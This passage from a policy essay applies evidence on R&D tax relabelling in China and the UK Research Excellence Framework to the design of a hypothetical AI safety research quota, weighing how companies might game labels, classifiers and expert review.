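| Small (under 50 million yuan) | 6% of sales | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| Medium (50–200 million yuan) | 4% of sales | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Large (over 200 million yuan) | 3% of sales | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The last column shows the evidence of relabelling. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, travel and equipment. A company's other administrative costs need not change when it does more research, but they fall if it reports office salaries as research. These costs fell abruptly at all three thresholds. For large companies, the drop equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

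Other kinds of cheating seem to have been less common. Companies could have reached the threshold by under-reporting their sales, but sales did not drop at the threshold. Inventing expenses was difficult because the tax authority had invoices from both buyers and sellers. Administrative costs did not drop when Chen and colleagues tested companies against the thresholds for other sizes.

A fall in administrative costs doesn't prove relabelling, since a company might have moved money from administration to research or started to record research it had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their main results hardly changed.

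### How much of the research was real

Chen and colleagues built a model of companies that could do more research, relabel other costs as research or ignore the programme, and adjusted it until the simulated companies behaved like the large ones in the data. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3% for a company at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Companies that found it hardest to expand their research relabelled the most.

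But real research also increased, by 16.4% at the median company that responded to the programme and by between 10.4% and 29.0% at the middle 80% of companies. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the four economists, said companies were "gaming the system a little bit" (The Duke Chronicle, *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018).

Relabelling made up 24.2% of all the research that companies reported, but a larger share of the increase. For example, a company that reports 100 million yuan of research might have relabelled 24.2 million, leaving 75.8 million of real research. If its real research has grown by 16.4%, it used to spend 65.1 million, so relabelling accounts for about 69% of the 34.9 million increase. This is only an illustration because it combines an average with a median. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), summarising an early version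 of the study under the same title, used a different method and put the relabelled share of the increase at 45%. By either calculation, a government that treated the whole reported increase as real would have greatly overestimated how much extra research it had bought.

In the model, a larger tax cut led to more real research but also to a higher share of relabelling, and the results depended heavily on auditing. For the same increase in real research, the Chinese programme cost the government more than an ordinary tax credit that nobody abused. But relabelling would be easier under a credit, because tax authorities would have to check many more companies. If companies relabelled 24% of their research under both schemes, the credit would cost more. The costs were equal only when relabelling under the credit fell to about 14%.

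### Applying both methods to a safety quota

The percentages can't be applied to AI companies. Chinese accountants had to decide whether a salary was for research or office work, which is usually clearer than whether a paper on robustness is about safety or capabilities, so relabelling would be easier for an AI company. But the company would also face far more public scrutiny than a medium-sized manufacturer, and its own safety researchers might object.

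A regulator can look for relabelled work by checking whether spending on related research falls as reported safety spending rises. Suppose a law requires a company to spend one third of a $9 billion research budget on safety, and it is $300 million short. The company probably has teams for product reliability, security and content moderation, whose work could be described as safety research. If its reported safety spending rises by $300 million while its reliability spending falls by $240 million, the regulator should ask whether anyone's work has changed. A regulator who counts papers could make the same comparison between safety papers and reliability papers.

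For this to work, companies would have to report the neighbouring categories too, starting before the mandate takes effect. The regulator couldn't look for a spike above the threshold, as Chen and colleagues did, because there are too few leading AI developers to form one. But with so few companies, it could audit each one closely, and close auditing made relabelling harder in China.

Benchmark correlations could help a regulator assess papers that claim to make a model safer. The regulator could ask the company to test the same model on safety and capability benchmarks before and after applying its technique. If only the safety score improves, the case for counting the paper as safety research is much stronger. A law could enforce this kind of norm. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tried to establish such norms, but that others easily ignored them in later work.

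However, such a test would not cover many safety papers. Ren and colleagues left out research on making models transparent because it had no established benchmarks, and interpretability is the largest topic in existing counts of safety papers. Requiring benchmark results would also penalise papers that describe a new danger without offering a remedy.

### Three rules for deciding what counts

Whatever evidence the regulator collects, somebody has to decide whether each paper counts as safety research. The company could decide, software could classify the abstracts, or independent experts could read the papers. A paper might, for example, describe a training method that makes a model follow long instructions more accurately. The researchers developed the method to improve a coding product, but it also makes the model less likely to do something its user didn't want.

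The paper could count as safety research whenever the company labels it that way. This rule takes almost no effort to apply, and the company knows better than anyone why it did the work. But Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to accept research as safety research when a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produces it. The company could therefore make its label more convincing by moving the researchers into its safety department or adding a respected colleague as an author. Corporate public relations and applications for safety grants also encourage presenting work as safety research. A regulator could punish false labels, but it would have trouble proving that this label was false.

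A keyword search is even easier to satisfy, since the company only has to put "alignment" or "risk" in the abstract. Classifying abstracts with a language model is harder to game, but it still relies on what the company chose to write there. The company could replace "improves performance on long coding tasks" with "reduces unintended actions by autonomous agents", and both descriptions might be true.

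The company could also test its wording in advance, which would be much faster than resubmitting a rejected paper. Another language model could write ten versions of the abstract in a minute, and if each has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one will pass 89% of the time. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but companies then could not find out what the law required. Having the classifier read the whole paper would help more, because authors would have to change the methods and results as well as the abstract.

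Experts could see that the instruction-following paper measures success mainly by how much code the model completes. They could also ask what the researchers would have done differently if they had cared only about the product. To pass their review, a company might add a small safety experiment to each capability paper and argue that safety was one of its main goals. It might also influence the choice of experts. Many qualified people have worked for the leading companies, written papers with their staff or received their grants, and excluding them all could leave very few. Even honest experts would disagree about some papers, as the arguments over robustness show.

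Expert reading is affordable for papers written by people, though it is often said to be too expensive. If three experts each spent four hours per paper, reading 100 papers would take 1,200 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $180,000, or 0.3% of the $60 million the papers might cost to produce.

A regulator could also combine the rules by accepting the company's labels and having experts check a random sample. The invented company relabelled four capability papers to bring its safety total to 44. Experts would have a 39% chance of picking at least one of those four if they read five of the 44 papers, and a 66% chance if they read ten. Whether that deters the company depends on the penalty and on whether the experts agree that a relabelled paper isn't about safety.

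## The United Kingdom: a limited number of papers, read by panels

British universities also compete for money with their publications, through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Each university can enter only a limited number, and panels of experts read and grade them. The results help to divide about £2 billion of public research funding a year. The REF is the main working example of an assessment that uses papers as evidence without rewarding their number.

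### How the REF works

The first national assessment took place in 1986, when university budgets were shrinking and the funders wanted a more transparent way to divide the money. Traag and Waltman (2018) trace its history in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*. By 1989, universities could submit up to two publications per researcher. In 1992 the assessors also collected the total number of publications, but they stopped doing so in 1996, a year after Australia began basing funding on that number.

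In the 2014 REF, universities submitted about 191,000 outputs in 36 fields. Four in five were journal articles, and the rest included books and conference papers. A panel in each field graded every output for originality, significance and rigour. Four stars meant world-leading, three internationally excellent, two internationally recognised and one nationally recognised. The funders published the share of each department's outputs at each grade, but not the grades of individual papers. Panels also graded the research environment and the effects that research had outside universities.

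| | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who count | Those the university chose to enter | All with significant responsibility for research | Average number over two years, from employment records |
| Outputs required | Normally four per researcher entered | 2.5 per full-time post | 2.5 per full-time post |
| Limits for one researcher | At most four | At least one, at most five | No minimum, and a university must explain more than five |
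| Weight of outputs in the overall result | 65% | 60% | 55% |

The plan for 2029 originally set no limit on outputs per researcher. Officials abandoned that idea in December 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2029 downgrades research culture, restores five output limit* (2025). The REF team published the final guidance on 11 November 2026, and universities must submit their work by November 2028 (REF 2029, 2026).

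In 2017–18, the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) distributed £685 million using a formula based on output grades. A four-star output counted four times as much as a three-star one, and lower grades earned practically nothing. Across the 42,481 four-star and 94,153 three-star outputs of 2014, that comes to about £10,400 a year for each four-star output and £2,600 for each three-star one. These figures are rough because the outputs came from the whole United Kingdom while the money went only to England, and because the formula also adjusts for staff numbers, expensive subjects and London costs.

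### Why slicing stops paying

Suppose a researcher has finished four excellent studies and could publish each one whole or split it into three papers. Under a flat payment per paper like Australia's, splitting triples the university's income from the studies. Under the British rules, with a limit of four papers, she could submit only four of the twelve, so the result depends on whether the panel gives the thinner papers a lower grade.

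| Rule | Four whole studies | Twelve slices |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment, no limit (Australian rate for 2002) | A$13,228 | A$39,684 |
| Payment by grade, no limit, slices get three stars | £41,600 | £31,200 |
| Payment by grade, no limit, slices get four stars | £41,600 | £124,800 |
| Payment by grade, limit of four, slices get three stars | £41,600 | £10,400 |
| Payment by grade, limit of four, slices get four stars | £41,600 | £41,600 |

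Slicing is unprofitable if the panel notices it, because payment rises steeply with the panel's rating. Even if the panel misses it, the funder pays nothing for the eight papers over the limit, however good they look.

The protection is weaker for a researcher with spare places. If she has finished only one four-star study, publishing it whole earns £10,400. Splitting it into four three-star papers earns the same amount, and if one of the four is still rated four stars, the total rises to £18,200. The 2021 switch to an average of 2.5 outputs per researcher reduced this problem. A department with 20 full-time researchers now has 50 places to fill, and its more productive members can usually fill any that others leave empty.

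The REF also lets a university ask for an unusually large piece of work to count as two outputs. At a meeting in January 2026, REF 2029 (2026) confirmed this option and ruled out counting anything three or four times. Without double counting, a long study that took five years would count the same towards the department's quota as an article that took five months.

The REF affects universities' funding, but a researcher applying for a job or promotion may still benefit from a longer list of publications. The REF therefore can't be expected to stop researchers from splitting one study into several papers.

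### Can citations predict the grades?

Funders could save the panels' time if citations reliably gave the same results. The correlation study for HEFCE's *The Metric Tide* (2015), a review of metrics in research assessment, tested whether they do by comparing the confidential 2014 grades of 149,670 individual outputs with 15 indicators.

The rank correlation with the grades was 0.25 for citation counts and 0.28 for normalised citation impact. The highest correlation for any indicator was only 0.34, for a measure of the journal's standing. Correlations were higher in some fields. For papers published in 2008, the correlation with citation counts was 0.68 in clinical medicine and 0.48 in computer science.

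Citation counts matched the panels' scores much less closely for newer papers. Across all fields, the correlation between the two fell from 0.38 for papers from 2008 to 0.15 for papers from 2013, the last year of the assessment period. HEFCE also used citations to predict which papers had four stars. About half of these predictions were right for 2008 papers, but only 36% for 2013 papers. A safety mandate with a yearly deadline would rely on papers at least as new when assessed as the 2013 papers were.

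Traag and Waltman argued that comparing individual papers was the wrong test, because the REF grades departments. For each university and field, they compared the share of outputs awarded four stars with the share among the 10% most cited for their field and year.

| Field | Correlation between the two shares | Typical difference in the four-star share (percentage points) | Typical change in funding if citations replaced panels |
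|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.89 | 5.9 | 27% |
| Physics | 0.86 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 7.3 | 46% |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 5.9 | 33% |

These correlations are for shares. When Traag and Waltman compared total numbers instead, the correlation in mathematics rose from 0.39 to 0.96, mostly because large departments have more of both kinds of paper. If a regulator compared AI companies' totals, citations might seem to agree with expert judgement only because some companies publish far more than others.

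### Why large groups are easier to judge

Predictions based on citations can be wrong about many papers and still be roughly right about a department, because some of the errors cancel out. HEFCE looked at 21,060 papers from 2008, of which 5,040 had four stars, and predicted four stars for any paper with at least 41 citations. This rule missed 2,545 four-star papers and wrongly picked 2,435 others. It was wrong about 24% of the papers, but the two kinds of error nearly offset each other, so its total of 4,930 was very close to the true one. HEFCE had chosen the cut-off to make the totals match.

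In a smaller group, they offset each other less completely. If each mistake is independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical error in the total for n papers is:

typical error = √(0.24 × n)

| Papers in the group | Expected four-star papers | Typical error | Error as a share of the four-star total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 239 | 15 | 6% |
| 157 (average for a physics submission) | 38 | 6 | 16% |
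| 40 | 10 | 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 64% |

The invented company in earlier examples publishes 40 safety papers a year. If experts would give ten of them the top grade, a citation rule would put the number between seven and 13 in about two-thirds of years and be further off in the rest. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes citations predict the grades of new papers as well as they did for papers that had been out for several years.

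Mistakes that all go in the same direction don't cancel out, however large the group. The citation database that Traag and Waltman used covered 95% of physics outputs but only 61% of those in computer science, where many papers appear at conferences. A department that published mainly at conferences could have lost credit for much of its best work, and AI safety research would have the same problem.

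The panels may also have favoured some specialties. *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process*, Dix's citation analysis of the 2014 computer science results, found signs of systematic bias between areas of the subject, which may have helped some universities at the expense of others. Citations can't show whether the panel undervalued an area or its researchers cite one another more. If a company's safety team works mostly on one topic, either kind of bias would affect nearly every paper it submitted.

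Nobody knows how consistent the REF panels are, because the funders have not had two panels grade the same outputs, as NeurIPS did with its committees. Traag and Waltman simulated a repeat of the assessment under two assumptions about how much reviewers err. In physics, replacing the panel's grades with citations changed the results only slightly more than a second panel might have. But some panels had citation data, and others may have looked it up, which would make citations and grades seem to agree more closely than they did.

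Even in physics, Traag and Waltman don't recommend replacing the panels, partly because researchers might start to pursue citations instead of good research. The correlations come from a time when British universities earned nothing directly from citations. Italy's experience suggests that the correlations would weaken if funding depended on citations.

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2012), drafted by journal editors and publishers, advises against using journal metrics in place of judging individual articles. A regulator who credited every paper at an approved venue would be using the venue in much the same way. In the Leiden Manifesto (2015), Waltman and four other specialists in research metrics recommended letting the people under assessment check the data. That would be essential for a company facing a fine, since existing counts of safety papers have missed whole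 groups of publications. Their recommendation to review indicators regularly and change them when necessary is harder to reconcile with a legal duty, because a company needs to know the rules before it starts the research.

### What it costs

A study cited by Traag and Waltman estimates that the 2014 REF cost £246 million. Spread over the seven years until the next REF, that is about £35 million a year, or 5% of what England alone distributed each year based on output grades. Universities bore £212 million of this total, mostly for choosing and preparing their submissions, while the panellists' time cost only £19 million.

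Even if panellists had spent all of that time on outputs, their time would have cost only about £100 per output, which can't have paid for much reading. Having three experts read one safety paper carefully would cost about $1,800. The REF is therefore evidence that governments can grade research cheaply on a huge scale, but weaker evidence about careful checking.

Anne-Wil Harzing, who also studied Australian output, has suggested assessing all of a university's publications with metrics to save the cost of selecting them. This would also remove the limit on the number of papers, which protects against researchers splitting one study into several papers.

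### The gaming that remained

In 2014, universities could choose which researchers to enter. In a department of 40 people with four papers each, the best ten researchers might have 30 four-star papers between them, and the other 30 researchers might have 15. If the department entered everyone, 28% of its papers would get four stars. If it entered only the best ten, 75% would. It would lose some funding but look far better in newspaper league tables, which use the percentages.

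The 2021 rules required universities to count all staff with significant responsibility for research. A university could still improve its results by removing research from some people's contracts. Wonkhe, a higher education policy website, describes the 2021 approach as relatively clear but not "gaming-proof".

Universities could also recruit people for their past work. In 2014, a university could submit papers by anyone it employed on the census date, even if they had done the research elsewhere. A professor who joined on a one-day-a-week contract a month before that date could bring four finished papers. The 2029 REF has no single census date. Times Higher Education's *REF 2029* reports that the exercise will instead measure staff numbers over two years.

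The 2029 rules also require a stronger link between a paper and the university that submits it. Under the January 2026 version of the guidance, an author must have worked at the university for at least 12 months, in a post that includes research and is at least a fifth of full-time (REF 2029 (2026)). For most outputs, that employment must fall close to the time of the research or publication. AI companies could exploit a weaker rule by hiring well-known academics, or buying a small research company, just before a deadline.

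Removing the minimum of one output per person lets a department with 20 full-time researchers fill its 50 places with five papers each from ten people and none from the other ten. EdCentral, a site that collects education news, notes the risk that universities will rely on a few strong performers. Departments will have to describe how well their outputs represent their research. Panels won't grade that statement directly, but will use it when they assess the research environment.

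Written statements are easy to embellish. In Times Higher Education's *Fears over 'polishing' of REF statements spark audit calls*, Simon Green of the University of Salford said misrepresentation would be hard to prove unless an audit found a technical breach. Another professor expected AI tools to make the statements indistinguishable. An AI company asked to describe its safety culture would also be tempted to embellish, and would have better AI tools for doing so.

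### What would have to change for AI companies

A regulator could ask each company for its best 20 safety papers of the year and pay experts to grade them. Six companies would submit 120 papers. Grading them would cost $216,000 at $1,800 per paper and take 18 people two weeks. The companies could generate thousands of other papers without adding to the experts' work.

Confidential research would need special arrangements. The REF's output guidance has a section on confidential outputs (REF 2029 (2025) lists it in the contents), so the problem isn't unique to AI. Experts could read a company's internal reports in a secure room under a legal duty of secrecy. A safety team that found a way around its own model's safeguards could then get credit without showing attackers how. But outside researchers couldn't try to repeat the work or challenge the grade, and the company would risk less embarrassment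 if a report turned out to be wrong.

Finding reviewers would be harder than paying them. More than 150 universities take part in the REF, so a panellist can leave the room when their own university comes up and still grade the rest. AI safety has few reviewers without ties to one of the handful of leading companies. A regulator might have to hire some reviewers full-time and forbid them to join a regulated company for a few years afterwards. It could also use experts in neighbouring subjects, such as computer security, who could judge whether an experiment was sound even if they didn't know which results were new.

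The REF is also too slow. Results for the current cycle are due in December 2029, according to EdCentral, so a paper published in January 2021 won't have an official grade for almost nine years. An AI company could replace its models many times in that time. A yearly assessment is feasible, since conferences review thousands of papers in about four months, but reviewers would have to judge significance before anyone had used the findings. A regulator could have them grade rigour in the first year, then check a sample of papers three years later to see which had proved useful.

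Grading mistakes would also matter more under a mandate. The REF has no pass mark, so a panel that wrongly gives a paper three stars instead of four costs the university about £7,800 a year. If a law required five top grades out of 20, the same mistake could put a company in breach. A levy that fell gradually as grades rose would make each mistake less expensive and give a company that already had five top grades a reason to seek more.

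A fixed pass mark could also get easier to reach over time. Traag and Waltman cite an earlier study that found panels were less strict about awarding four stars in 2014 than in 2008. When universities share a fixed budget, generous grading for everyone makes little difference to the money each receives. Under a mandate, the same generosity would let every company comply with weaker research. The regulator could guard against this by mixing a few papers from earlier years into each new batch and checking whether their grades had risen.

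Finally, the regulator would have to decide how many papers to request. A British university that reports more researchers must submit more outputs but can also earn more money. An AI company that reported more safety researchers would only have to submit more papers, so it would have a reason to report fewer. The regulator could avoid this by basing the number on all of the company's research staff. Even then, a company with 100 safety researchers and one with 400 might both submit 20 excellent papers, and the regulator couldn't tell from the grades which company had put a third of its research effort into safety.
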